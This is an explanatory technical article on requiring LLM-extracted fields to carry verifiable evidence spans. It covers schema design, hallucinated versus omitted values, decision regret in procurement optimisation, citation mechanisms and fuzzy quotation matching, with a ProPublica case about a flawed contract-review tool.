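# Evidence-grounded extraction as a guard against hallucinated fields in automated decisions

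## What does it mean to ground an extracted field in evidence?

Evidence-grounded extraction turns documents into structured data and requires each value to come with the passage that supports it. Companies now use large language models to read contracts, invoices, reports and medical notes and fill in a fixed list of fields, such as a due date, a price or a dose. A second program then uses these values to schedule a payment, add up a total or plan an order. That program never receives the document, so it treats a number the model invented the same as one the model read. Grounding adds a check between the model and the second program by withholding any value that has no supporting quotation.

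Each slot is a *field*, and the *schema* is the fixed list of fields and their types. The *evidence span* is the passage that supports a value. The *gate* is the checking step, and the *downstream model* is the program that uses the values.

### One contract, from the page to the order

In *Contract2Plan*, a design for procurement software, Agarwal (2026) follows one short supply contract through such a system. Agarwal invented the contract but gave it features typical of real ones. It is an addendum, in force from May 1, 2025, for one part delivered to one site. The first clause sets the minimum order quantity (MOQ) at 150 units per order line. The second lowers the MOQ to 100 for the rest of a quarter once the buyer has taken 600 units in that quarter. Other clauses set a lead time of six weeks (ten for orders placed from August to October), lower the price as quantity rises, and let the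 supplier cap shipments at 250 units a month.

The schema for this document has fields for the MOQ, which must be a whole number or empty, and for the lead time, monthly cap, price tiers and validity dates. It also records the evidence spans (document, start, end, version) and a confidence score from 0 to 1, meant to express how likely the value is to be right. A lawyer's schema has different fields. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), which compares models on contract extraction, uses 26, including governing law, renewal notice period and annual contract value, and also has the model return the supporting text.

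A search step first finds the clauses about the part and the supplier. The language model then turns them into a record in JSON, a plain-text format for named values. The record contains an MOQ of 150 and pointers to lines of the addendum. Ordinary code converts weeks into planning periods and matches names to the company's own identifiers. A gate then blocks the MOQ if it has no evidence span, following Agarwal's rule of "no evidence, no effect on the optimization model".

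If it passes, it becomes arithmetic. Let $x$ be the quantity ordered in a month, $z$ a switch that is 1 if the buyer orders that month and 0 if not, and $M$ a constant large enough never to matter. The optimiser must then respect

$$x \ge 150\,z, \qquad x \le M z, \qquad x \le 250.$$

The second condition forces the order to zero when $z = 0$, and the first forces it to at least 150 when $z = 1$. The buyer can therefore order nothing, or anything from 150 to 250 units. If the model had written 100 in the MOQ field, an order of 120 would satisfy every condition, and the supplier would round it up to 150 and bill for that. Checks inside the optimiser would not reveal the mistake, because the optimiser has only the number.

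The sample record in Agarwal's example lists its five line pointers together at the end, not next to the fields they support. A person can match them up easily, but a program checking the value 150 has no way to determine which of the five lines to read. A gate needs evidence attached to each field, as Agarwal's own description of the schema specifies.

### Marking words and writing values

Before language models, most extraction programs labelled each word in a text as part of some field or of none, so their output was always a piece of the text. Such a program could label the wrong number, such as the 100 in the volume clause, but it could not return 200, because 200 does not appear in the addendum.

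A language model writes the value afresh, one fragment at a time, choosing each by how well it fits the document, the instructions and what the model learned in training. The result is usually a faithful copy, but nothing in the process guarantees it. *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, credits generative methods, which have won out over the alternatives, with producing a whole record in one pass. This avoids the errors that accumulate when one program passes its output to another. The survey also lists these methods' failures, which include producing words and arguments that do not exist in the text.

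Models typically fill the gap with something sensible. In *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* (2025), a study of chemistry procedures, models often returned information that human annotators had deliberately left out because the text only implied it. The models completed the procedure from knowledge of how such experiments normally go. An invented MOQ will likewise tend to be a round, ordinary number, so a range check that rejects absurd values will accept it.

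Asking the model for an evidence span recovers part of the benefit of highlighting. The model still composes the value freely, but it must also copy a span from the source, and a program can check that the copied text appears there.

### The definition and procedure in BatteryLake

Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026), in *BatteryLake*, give the idea an exact form. Their system collects public datasets on how batteries age. The basic facts about each dataset (the chemistry, the nominal capacity, the test temperature) lie scattered over web pages and papers, and a chemistry guessed from a dataset's name would corrupt every analysis built on it. Their extractor takes a set of fields and an ordered list of source documents, and it assigns four things to each field $f$:

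$$f \longmapsto (v_f,\; e_f,\; s_f,\; c_f).$$

The entry for each field $f$ contains a value $v_f$, which is $\bot$ if the value is not stated; a verbatim span $e_f$; a label $s_f$ for the document the span comes from; and a confidence score $c_f$. If $v_f \neq \bot$, the grounding constraint requires that $e_f$ occur in the document $s_f$ and entail $v_f$. For the supply contract, an entry might be the field MOQ, the value 150, the span "the MOQ per PO line is 150 units", the label Addendum No. 3 and a score of 0.97.

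The constraint requires two checks, one much harder than the other. The *location check* tests whether a span occurs in the document, which only takes string comparison. The *support check* tests whether the span entails the value, which takes reading. For example, the price list in the addendum includes the words "150–299 units". That span passes the location check and even contains the number 150, but it doesn't support any MOQ, because 150 is only the quantity at which a discount begins.

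BatteryLake extracts fields in two stages. In the first, the model reads the dataset's landing page, on a repository such as Zenodo or GitHub, and tries to fill every field. The prompt requires a verbatim quotation for each value and forbids filling gaps from general knowledge, so the model may not infer the chemistry from the dataset's name or the shape of a cell from a familiar product code. In the second, a program searches the page for each quotation and resets the value to $\bot$ if the quotation isn't there.

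In the second stage, the model reads the companion paper only for fields that are still empty or score below a threshold, and the program searches the paper for the new quotations. The landing page takes priority because it describes the files the laboratory released, while the paper may cover cells or conditions left out of the release. A value from the paper replaces one from the page only if its score is strictly higher, and it keeps its source label. Fields that still score low go to a review queue along with flagged conflicts. A person then confirms or edits each row, which shows the field, value, quotation, source and score.

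The string search automatically enforces only half of the grounding constraint here, that the quotation occurs in the source. Whether the quotation entails the extracted value depends on the prompt and, for fields that reach the queue, on the reviewer. A field with a genuine but irrelevant quotation and a high score therefore skips the queue.

Zhu and colleagues write that reviewers are shown both candidates when sources disagree, but their algorithm flags a disagreement only if the paper's value does not have the higher score. A higher-scoring value from the paper overwrites the other without a flag. In procurement, the same rule could let a master agreement's MOQ of 100 replace an addendum's 150 because the model gave the first a higher score. An implementer should also reset the score of any value that fails the string search. The printed algorithm does not, so an invented value with a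 high score would leave behind an empty field with that score, which a correct value from the paper might be unable to beat.

Zhu and colleagues don't report a measured error rate for the extractor, so BatteryLake is useful as a specification, but evidence of how well the guard works has to come from other sources.

### Kinds of error, and kinds of emptiness

An extracted field can be wrong in three ways, and there is one case in which returning nothing is correct. The addendum has an example of each, for a buyer who has not yet reached the 600 units at which the minimum drops.

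| Field | In the addendum | The system returns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment term | nothing | 30 days | hallucinated field |
| MOQ | 150 units | 100 units | misread field |
| Monthly cap | 250 units | "not stated" | omission |
| Payment term | nothing | "not stated" | correct abstention |

An evidence requirement helps much more with some of these errors than with others. No passage in the addendum could support a payment term of 30 days, so the model must leave the evidence blank, make up a quotation or attach an irrelevant one. The misread MOQ comes with a real sentence that contains the number 100, and the omitted cap leaves the gate with nothing to test.

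Zhu and colleagues' objective also treats these cases unevenly. The extractor should return values for as many fields as possible while keeping the error rate among returned values under a bound. Inventions and misreadings count toward that error rate, while an omission only lowers the number of fields filled. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, a paper on confidence scores for business documents, gives the usual reason for this ranking: a silently wrong value is more dangerous than a visibly absent one. That reason applies only when the absence is visible. If the optimiser treats an empty cap field as "no cap" and plans for 400 units a month, the omission is as silent as a wrong number.

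Correct abstention needs to be measured separately and carefully, because a system that always answers "not stated" will abstain every time it should. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test on Indian outpatient prescriptions, measures the share of absent fields that a model leaves blank and counts any value there as a fabrication. For fields that are present but hard to read, it compares how often the model attempts an answer with how often it does so for clearly legible fields. A low rate on the hard-to-read fields is a sign of caution only if the rate on the legible ones is high.

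A field can be empty in more than one way. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Contextual AI, distinguishes fields that are *present*, with a value; *null*, the JSON symbol for explicitly empty; and *missing*, with the field's name absent from the output. It scores an omission if the correct record has a value and the field is missing, and a hallucination if the correct record has null and the model supplies a value. An unrelated benchmark also called *ExtractBench*, published in July 2026, scores null and missing identically.

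Either convention works for grading. In a running system, a null is worth distinguishing from a missing field, because a null shows that the model reached the field and returned nothing, while a missing field may only mean that the output ended early.

Null has a second ambiguity, which doesn't arise in either benchmark. Agarwal's schema permits a null MOQ only where the contract explicitly says there is no minimum. In BatteryLake, $\bot$ means that no source mentions the matter. The optimiser can order a single unit in the first case but should wait for an answer in the second. If a schema uses one symbol for both, the optimiser will treat any contract that doesn't mention a minimum as if it had none. The schema therefore needs separate codes for "none" and "not stated", and should require evidence for "none".

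### Why an empty slot gets filled

Much of the pressure to invent values comes from the required output format. The large providers offer a mode, usually called structured outputs, that forces a model's answer into a given schema. It uses *constrained decoding*, in which software compiles the schema into a grammar and, at each step, blocks every fragment of text that would break it. After writing the name of the MOQ field, the model can only start a whole number, or write null if the developer allowed it, so it cannot remark that the contract has no such clause.

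Developers can easily forget to allow for null. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide requires every field to be marked as mandatory, so developers have to imitate an optional field by allowing null. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide, schemas derived from Java classes mark every property as required, and the software ignores attempts to mark one as optional. Requiring every field also removes one of the three states, the missing field, so an omission in a completed record can only appear as null.

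The mode guarantees only the record's form. The record will parse and the MOQ will be a whole number, but that number may be false. OpenAI warns that adherence to the schema can produce hallucinations when the input is unrelated to it, and Google's *Structured outputs* guide advises developers to validate values and plan for output that fits the schema but is wrong. Ferguson and colleagues likewise found records that parsed perfectly but had errors in their content.

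In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models the same input and question and changed only the answer format. In the main test, the input was a social-media post with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and the question was how people had reacted, so any definite answer was invented. The models answered in prose, then in JSON where every field accepted "insufficient evidence" or null, then in JSON with required fields and no such option. The table gives the percentage of answers with invented content.

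| Model | Prose | JSON with an escape value | JSON, all fields required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (mostly refused) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (always refused) |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100 | 60–100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 shows the format's effect most clearly, since it invented almost nothing when it could decline and always invented when it could not. The format explains less for the open-weight models, which had at most 26 billion parameters, than Usman's framing suggests, because most of them already invented nearly every time in prose. Haiku moved in the opposite direction but broke the format, which a production system would register as a crash. The inputs are synthetic, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both since released newer models, so the percentages will have dated faster than the mechanism.

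In a second test, on customer-support tickets, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled every field correctly once they had the call transcript, so inability to read was not the problem. Instructions did not reliably help. OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values when the input does not fit. Usman's explicit ban on inferring sentiment cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%, but when fields were required it made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5 (with only ten trials per model).

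Studies of other documents report similar results, at least for small or older models. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) reports that models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters recovered 93 to 100% of the values present in hydropower regulations, but only 15 to 43% of the values they returned were correct, because they supplied plausible figures where the documents had none. *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 performed very poorly on passages of legal text that lacked the requested item.

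Kumar reads each document twice, once with a prompt that asks for each field in turn and once with a prompt for a free list of its contents. The field-by-field prompt tends to produce invented values for absent fields, which Kumar attributes to "completion pressure". The free-list prompt relieves that pressure but tends to miss fields that are not visually prominent.

The type of the field also matters. On the support tickets without a transcript, GPT-5.5 invented a customer mood in 20 of 20 trials when it had to choose from a fixed list, but a customer quotation in none of 20, because a text field can hold "no quote available". An MOQ field is like the fixed list, since a whole number cannot express doubt. The evidence field can, because it holds text, but it also gives the model another field to fill. When Usman forced small open-weight models to follow a schema that asked for a representative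 reaction, they typically quoted one that nobody had written, even though they could have returned null. Requiring a quotation can therefore produce an invented quotation alongside the invented number, and the requirement only helps if a program checks that the quoted words appear in the document.

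## What does one wrong field do to the decision?

Suppose a buyer needs 60 units of a part, and any surplus is worthless. Supplier A charges 10 per unit, while supplier B charges 13 and has no minimum order. An optimiser picks the cheapest order that satisfies every limit in its input. The damage from a wrong field is the *regret*, which is the cost of the chosen order minus the cost of the best order under the true values.

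Suppose A's contract sets a minimum order quantity of 150 units and the extraction misses it. The optimiser orders 60 units from A at an expected cost of 600. A rounds the order up to 150 and bills 1,500. B would have supplied the 60 units for 780, so the regret is 720.

Now suppose A's contract has no minimum, but the language model outputs one of 150. The optimiser compares a cost of 1,500 from A with 780 from B and orders from B. A would have charged 600, so the regret is 180.

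The comparison depends on the size of the minimum. Let $d$ be the number of units needed, $a$ and $b$ the two suppliers' prices, and $m$ a minimum of at least $d$. Then

$$R_{\text{missed}} = \max(0,\; am - bd), \qquad R_{\text{invented}} = \min(am,\; bd) - ad.$$

| Minimum | Regret if real but missed | Regret if invented |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 100 |
| 90 | 120 | 180 |
| 150 | 720 | 180 |
| 500 | 4,220 | 180 |

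An invented minimum never costs more than $(b-a)d$, here 180, because the buyer can always fall back on B. The cost of a missed minimum has no such limit, but for minimums below 96 units, the invented minimum is the more expensive mistake. A missed minimum of 70, for example, costs nothing, because paying A for 70 units was still the cheapest option.

### Loosened and tightened constraints

A missed minimum loosens a constraint, so the optimiser can choose orders that the contract forbids. If the chosen order still satisfies the contract, the regret is exactly zero, because that order was cheaper than every permitted alternative. If it breaks the contract, the cost depends on how supplier A responds. A might round the order up, reject it or deliver late.

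An invented minimum tightens a constraint, so any order the optimiser chooses is still allowed and the buyer pays the planned price. The regret is the value lost by excluding better orders, which is small when a good fallback exists. If B did not exist and the buyer could store only 100 units, an invented minimum of 150 would leave no feasible order, and the optimiser would return no solution.

One mistake is also easier to notice than the other. If a bill comes to 1,500 when the plan was 600, someone will probably check the contract again. The order from B arrives at exactly the planned price, so nobody has a reason to check. The buyer could overpay by 180 on every order for years, and four such overpayments add up to the loss from the one surprising invoice.

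An invented limit tightens a constraint, but an invented permission, such as a right to return surplus stock or a volume clause that lowers the MOQ, loosens one and can be as costly as a missed minimum.

This matters for evidence checks because they test only the values that the language model returned. They can catch the invented minimum that costs 180, but not the missed minimum that costs 720. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore use two separate checks in *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, which presents a program for repairing optimisation models. One check looks in the problem description for support for every part of the optimisation model. The other looks in the model for every requirement in the description, because a model can pass the first check and still be incomplete.

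### Five hundred simulated contracts

Agarwal tested the cost of misread fields in a simulation that extends the two-supplier problem over five periods. Each of its 500 instances has one item, with a random demand of 0 to 80 units per period that the buyer must meet. A cheap supplier has an MOQ of 50, 100, 150 or 200 units, rounds smaller orders up to that minimum, and delivers after one, two or three periods. Emergency purchases take the place of supplier B. They arrive immediately but cost $4 to $12 more per unit, and they cover any late delivery.

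Agarwal then corrupted the two contract fields at assumed rates. The MOQ moved one step down with probability 0.30 and one step up with probability 0.10. The lead time became one period too short with probability 0.25 and one too long with probability 0.10. Some changes had no effect because the value was already at the end of its range, which left 235 instances with at least one wrong field.

The buyer could choose among nine order sizes in each of five periods, giving $9^5 = 59{,}049$ possible schedules. A program priced all of them, picked the cheapest under the corrupted fields and calculated what it would cost under the true ones. The regret was that cost minus the cost of the cheapest schedule under the true fields.

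Mean regret was $142.33, or 5.40% of the mean optimal cost. The median was zero, the 99th percentile was $1,569.61, and the maximum was $2,242.22. Only 136 instances had any regret, so about 42% of those with a wrong field had none.

In 83 instances (16.6%), the plan included an order below the true minimum. Their mean regret was $523.68, so they account for most of the total:

$$\frac{83 \times 523.68}{500 \times 142.33} \approx \frac{43{,}465}{71{,}165} \approx 61\%.$$

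Of the 83 instances, 24 also had a wrong lead time, so the MOQ was not the only cause of that 61%. Agarwal's breakdown by type of error separates the effects better. The table leaves out 12 instances in which one field was too strict and the other too lenient.

| Error | Instances | Mean regret | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOQ too low | 83 | $343.02 | $0.00 |
| MOQ too high | 21 | $102.53 | $9.71 |
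| Lead time too short | 70 | $242.74 | $12.25 |
| Lead time too long | 21 | $160.93 | $42.68 |
| MOQ too low and lead time too short | 24 | $544.70 | $214.57 |
| MOQ too high and lead time too long | 4 | $699.87 | $758.18 |

Single errors follow the same pattern as the two-supplier example. On average, an MOQ that is too low costs more than three times as much as one that is too high, but its median cost is zero. (The 83 instances in the top row and the 83 with a planned violation are different groups that share 59 instances.) At least 18 of those 59 plans broke the minimum with no regret, because rounding up made the order as good as the best one.

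Agarwal describes an MOQ and a lead time that are both too low as the riskiest combination. The breakdown shows a higher mean when both are too high, but four instances are too few to establish a ranking. They do show that overstating both can be expensive, probably because the optimiser drops the cheap supplier and pays emergency prices instead.

The simulation gives little evidence of how often such losses occur in practice, because Agarwal chose the error rates and made downward errors on the MOQ three times as likely as upward ones. The mean regret among instances with a wrong field, about $303, is easier to apply to other error rates. If an extractor corrupted one contract in 20 with the same mix of errors, mean regret across all contracts would fall to about $15.

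The simulation is even less informative about hallucinated fields. Every simulated contract has a minimum and a lead time, and every error shifts one of them by a step. These errors are misreadings, and many would come with a genuine quotation, like the MOQ of 100 in the addendum, so an evidence requirement might fail to prevent much of this regret.

The simulation also doesn't test Agarwal's gate, repair rules or theorem. Its "verified" plan is the best plan under the true values, which the program already has, so $142.33 is the most that a perfect check could save per instance. A real gate would save less, because it would miss some errors and withhold some correct values.

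### A lead time misread by one period

Agarwal also works through a three-period example by hand but states the wrong regret. Demand is 50 units per period. The cheap supplier charges 10 per unit, has a minimum order quantity (MOQ) of 100 and takes two periods to deliver. Emergency units cost 20 each, and storing a unit for one period costs 0.1.

Agarwal's reference plan orders 100 cheap units in period 1, and they arrive in period 3. Emergency purchases cover the first two periods. The buyer pays 1,000 for the cheap units, 2,000 for the emergency units and 5 to store the 50 left over, for a total of 3,005. Agarwal then supposes that the extractor reads the lead time as one period instead of two and that the planner orders in period 2. The delivery arrives after the last period, so the buyer pays 3,000 for emergency units and 1,000 for useless stock. The reported regret of 995 is the difference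 between this 4,000 total and 3,005.

The reference plan is not the best one, however. Buying all 150 units urgently costs 3,000. An optimiser with the wrong lead time would not order in period 2 either. It would expect an order in period 1 to arrive in time for two periods of demand:

| Cheap order placed in | Cost expected with a one-period lead time | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 1,000 + 1,000 + 5 = 2,005 | 3,005 |
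| Period 2 | 1,000 + 2,000 + 5 = 3,005 | 4,000 |

The optimiser would order in period 1, and the buyer would pay 3,005. The true best cost is 3,000, so the regret is 5. The 500-instance simulation avoids this mistake because it searches every schedule for the cheapest.

The corrected example shows why a budget overrun is a poor measure of a field's importance. With the wrong lead time, the buyer planned to spend 2,005 and spent 3,005, an overrun of 1,000, but the regret was only 5 because a correct lead time would have saved no more than that. With the missed minimum, the overrun was 900 and the regret 720. A small change to the facts can also change the regret greatly. If the true lead time were three periods, the same order would arrive too late to use, and the regret would rise from 5 to 1,000.

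### When the language model also writes the constraints

In Agarwal's design, the language model supplies numbers and ordinary code turns them into constraints. Other systems have the language model write the entire optimisation model from a description, which allows many more kinds of error. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists 83 kinds: 18 in the objective, 18 in the decision variables, 31 in the constraints and 16 in the code.

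Their types "Constraint Too Weak" and "Constraint Too Strong" correspond to loosening and tightening. In their example of a weak constraint, each customer must be assigned to exactly one service centre, but the model writes "at most one", so the plan can save money by leaving customers without service. A constraint is too strong if, for example, it requires one warehouse to supply all of a customer's demand when the business allows several to share it.

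A third type of error, the misuse of threshold or boundary parameters, most resembles a misread field. The formula is right, but the number belongs to something else, such as another truck's capacity. Li and colleagues consider these errors especially hard to spot because the formula looks reasonable. Fixed code prevents a language model from reversing an inequality or forgetting to declare a variable, but it doesn't prevent this error, because it will put any well-formed number into the formula.

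Developers often test a generated optimization model by comparing its optimal value with a known answer. Li and colleagues had experts inspect 6,292 optimization models, written by 13 language models for 484 problems. Among those with the right optimal value, the experts found errors in 1.0% to 31.1%, depending on the language model. These rates are dated because the language models are no longer current and the study left out stronger ones, which made too few errors on these problems.

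Checking past decisions cannot replace checking the field, because a missing constraint changes nothing when the best plan already satisfies it. If the buyer in the two-supplier example needs 200 units, ordering them all from A is correct whether or not the optimiser has the minimum of 150. A trial run on that order would pass, but the missing field would cost 720 if demand later fell to 60.

How much an evidence requirement can help depends on how often each kind of error occurs. *ORThought* (2025), a study of generated logistics models, found that incorrectly formulated elements outnumbered both missing and baseless ones. Writing constraints is a different task from filling fields, but the result hints that invented values, the errors an evidence check handles best, may not be the most common.

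More recent results also suggest that broken constraints are the main problem. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 current models 31 tasks from paid consulting projects and compared their plans with the human experts' plans that the clients had accepted. Plans that met every constraint averaged between 97% and 101% of the quality of the experts' plans, but the share of plans that met every constraint ranged from 45% to 88%.

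The best model, Grok 4.6, scored 86.55 against the experts' 100. Infeasible plans caused 11.61 points of the 13.45-point gap, or about 86%, and worse results on feasible plans caused the other 1.84. This split is partly due to the scoring rule, which gives an infeasible plan zero even when a supplier could make it workable, though expensive, by rounding up an order. The failures also reflect the whole task of building and solving a model, not just reading errors.

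### A "hallucination tax" that measures something else

In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026) simulated 70 inventory problems in which a language model, trained to imitate a shop manager, described the business in conversation. In their own system, one language model collected the parameters and conventional algorithms calculated when and how much to order. Its costs were 32.1% lower than those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which held the conversation and made the decision alone. Duan and colleagues call the difference a "hallucination tax", but it does not isolate the cost of wrong fields, because the two systems also calculated orders differently.

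They then gave GPT-4o the true parameters, so it had no conversation to misinterpret. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from its earlier ones, and their system's costs were still 33.4% lower than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's main weakness was therefore in calculating a policy, and the 32.1% mostly measures the effect on costs of using a language model in place of an optimiser.

One of Duan and colleagues' cases shows both problems. For a shop with room for 80 units, GPT-4o recommended reordering whenever stock fell to 89 and filling up to 80, which is impossible. Given the true parameters, it stayed within the limit, but its policy still cost more than necessary. Duan and colleagues did not test the optimiser in their own system with the true parameters, so the study cannot isolate the cost of that system's extraction errors.

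### Contract values at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

In June 2025, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on a US government tool that got contract fields wrong. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, had built it to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. A language model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value. A second pass then decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that Veterans Affairs could do without. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

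The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Those values add up to about $37.4 billion. Each error changes the total by its full amount, whereas an error in an optimiser's input may not change its decision at all.

ProPublica analyzed the prompts and traced some of the wrong values to outdated versions of contracts and others to irrelevant numbers on the page. The tool gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document. Public databases such as USASpending already had the correct values, so the department did not need a language model for this field.

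Many of these errors would probably have passed a location check, because an irrelevant number or a value from an outdated contract still appears in a real passage. The same figure appeared for 1,100 contracts, which suggests that they shared text, perhaps from a standard form, though the reporting does not identify its source. Counting repeated values would have exposed the problem without any quotations.

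The evidence for the errors themselves is strong. ProPublica's reporters had the code and the list of flagged contracts, and Lavingia acknowledged the mistakes. *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, an account from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes how the reporters also checked cancellations on public contracting sites and spoke to people who knew the work.

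How the wrong values affected decisions is much less clear. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, but did not show that an inflated value caused any of those cancellations. The tool's written reasons mostly concerned whether a service was "direct patient care". Lavingia said that staff later corrected the values and that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it. ProPublica reported that two senators later asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

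One flagged contract, for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients, had no wrong values. The model had returned "not found" for every field, and the second pass still marked the contract for cancellation, partly because it had no evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support".

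## How is a quotation tied to the document?

The difficulty of a location check depends on how the system obtains its quotation. The language model can copy a passage, which a program then searches for in the document. It can return a position, such as a clause number, and a program fetches the words from there. Or it can return only the value, and a program looks for that value in the document.

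Each method can go wrong on the supply addendum. A model that copies the minimum order quantity (MOQ) clause may change a word or make up the whole clause. A model that returns a clause number always points to real text, but it may be the wrong clause. If the model returns only the value 150, software that searches for it finds it in both the MOQ clause and the price list's "150–299 units". The search would match the price list even if the addendum had no MOQ and the model had made up the 150, so searching afterwards can attach real evidence to a hallucinated field.

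### Restricting the model to real passages

*Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind question-answering system that was an early attempt to rule out invented quotations. The model wrote an answer, a document title and a quotation in a fixed syntax, and software blocked any fragment of the quotation that departed from the document. This is constrained decoding with the source text in place of a schema. Although every quotation was therefore verbatim, human raters found the answers plausible and supported only 80% of the time on one set of factual questions and 67% on a set of open-ended ones.

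Anthropic's citations feature has the model point to passages in the document. According to Anthropic's *Citations* guide, software first splits the document into sentences. The model uses a compact format to mark the sentences it relies on, and software turns each mark into a document number, a position and the quoted text. The position is a character range for plain text and a page range for a PDF. The May 2026 edition of the guide guaranteed that citations contain valid pointers to the documents. The November edition describes the same mechanism but omits that guarantee.

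A valid pointer proves only that the passage exists. According to Anthropic's *Citations* (2024), a set of worked examples, the citation feature never cites less than a sentence. If one sentence gives a lead time of six weeks and an exception of ten weeks, the citation is the same whichever number the model returns.

Anthropic's citations feature does not work with a strict schema. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide, a request for both returns an error because citations have to sit between pieces of text, which strict JSON does not allow. Anthropic suggests asking for one line per field, in the form "field: value", and assembling the record in code. The code must check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because Anthropic guarantees neither. If the prompt asks for JSON without strict mode, the request succeeds but may return few or no citations.

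A developer who needs a strict schema can number the clauses in the prompt and add a clause-number field beside each value. Code then uses that number to fetch the clause. Anthropic's schemas cannot set a minimum or maximum for a number, so the code must also reject clause numbers that don't exist.

Anthropic also allows at most 16 fields that accept more than one type in a strict request, counting every nullable field. The 26-field contract schema in *A Few Good Clauses* would therefore need two requests if every value could be null, even if missing evidence were marked with an empty string instead of null. Making the fields non-nullable would avoid the limit but bring back the pressure to invent values.

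### How LangExtract locates a quotation

Google's LangExtract, an open-source Python library, has the model copy text and then uses software to locate it. In *Introducing LangExtract*, Google promises exact character offsets for every extracted entity, but it warns in the library's documentation that models occasionally return text from the examples in the prompt instead of from the document. LangExtract leaves the position empty for text it cannot find, and the developer has to filter those results out. The library works with a schema, which it derives from the developer's examples, according to Google's *LangExtract* package page.

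A version of the library for the programming language Elixir mirrors the matching rules of Google's version 1.6.0. Its guide, *Alignment and Spans*, describes them in order:

1. Look for the extraction's words as an unbroken run in the source, ignoring capitals.
2. If that fails, accept the longest run that begins with the extraction's first word.
3. If that fails too, accept an approximate match that covers at least 75% of the extraction's words, provided that matched words make up at least a third of the source passage.

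Suppose the contract contains "minimum order quantity is 100 units" and the model copies it with 150 in place of 100. The exact search fails, and the second rule then accepts "minimum order quantity is", a real passage that stops just before the number. If the developer switches that rule off, the third rule accepts the whole phrase, because five of its six words match (83%).

The Elixir version labels these matches as inexact, so a gate can reject them. Google's recommended filter for the Python library checks only whether a position exists. If the Python library follows the same rules, the altered MOQ would pass that filter.

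LangExtract also checks only the extracted text. The model can attach further data, called attributes, to an extraction, and the Elixir guide describes these as untrusted. If a developer stores the MOQ clause as the text and the number 150 as an attribute, LangExtract locates the clause but does not check the number.

### Allowing for copying errors

Models often miscopy real passages, so an exact search rejects some genuine evidence. In *SAFEPASSAGE*, Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025) had nine models extract dates, judges, places and similar details from Canadian refugee cases and give a short supporting passage for each. Even the best models' passages failed an exact search 5–10% of the time. The worst model, Llama 4 Scout, miscopied 42% of its passages.

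Most of these changes look like tidying. The models corrected spelling, capitals and scanning errors, so "o ctober 2007" became "October 2007". They also added or dropped words, and one replaced an English word with a French one.

The failure rate is probably much lower for newer models and cleaner text. In *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to extract 1,445 entries from 85 machine-readable publications. Automated checks flagged ten minor discrepancies in the quotations, or about 0.7% of entries. At that rate a person can review every failed match, but at 5–10% a large company would withhold many good values.

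Barrow and colleagues' remedy is *local alignment*, a method that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. The algorithm finds the stretch of the document most similar to the model's quotation, allowing for characters that differ or are absent from one side. If the aligned stretch has length $L$, counting the gaps, and $M$ characters match, the score is

$$s = \frac{M}{L}.$$

The system keeps the extraction if $s \ge 0.6$ and otherwise flags it as a possible hallucination. In Barrow and colleagues' example, the passage gives the date of a hearing. Vertical bars mark the matching characters.

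```
document   date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012
           ||||   |||||||||||| |||||||||||||||
model      date--- of hearing January 17, 2012
```

The model dropped the three characters "(s)" and capitalised the month. The other 31 of the 35 characters match, so the score is $31/35 = 0.886$ and the passage is accepted. An exact search would have rejected it, even though the date is right.

The altered MOQ clause does even better:

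```
document   minimum order quantity is 100 units
           |||||||||||||||||||||||||||| ||||||
model      minimum order quantity is 150 units
```

Only one character differs, so the score is $34/35 = 0.97$. No cut-off can accept the harmless hearing date and reject the wrong MOQ, because the MOQ scores higher. A digit that changes an order by 50 units has the same weight in the alignment as a bracket.

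A stricter rule for numbers would handle this case. The program could tolerate differences in letters and punctuation but require every digit to match. The hearing date would still pass, and the altered MOQ would fail. The rule would also reject some quotations in which the model had correctly repaired a badly scanned number. Words such as "not" and "except" need similar treatment, since dropping one can reverse a clause's meaning while barely lowering the score.

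Another weakness of the formula is that $L$ is the length of the aligned stretch, which may cover only part of the quotation. If the model invents a long sentence around one real phrase, the best alignment may be that phrase alone, with a score near 1. Whether this happens depends on the penalties for mismatches and gaps, which Barrow and colleagues do not give. LangExtract's approximate rule avoids the problem by measuring the match as a share of all the words in the extraction. An implementer of SafePassage could add the same requirement.

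### Giving the support check the right text

Alignment also recovers the document's own wording, which Barrow and colleagues pass to the support check instead of the model's copy. Checking a value against the copy would only compare one of the model's outputs with another. In the MOQ example, the copy contains "150 units" and appears to confirm a value of 150, but the document contains "100 units", which contradicts it.

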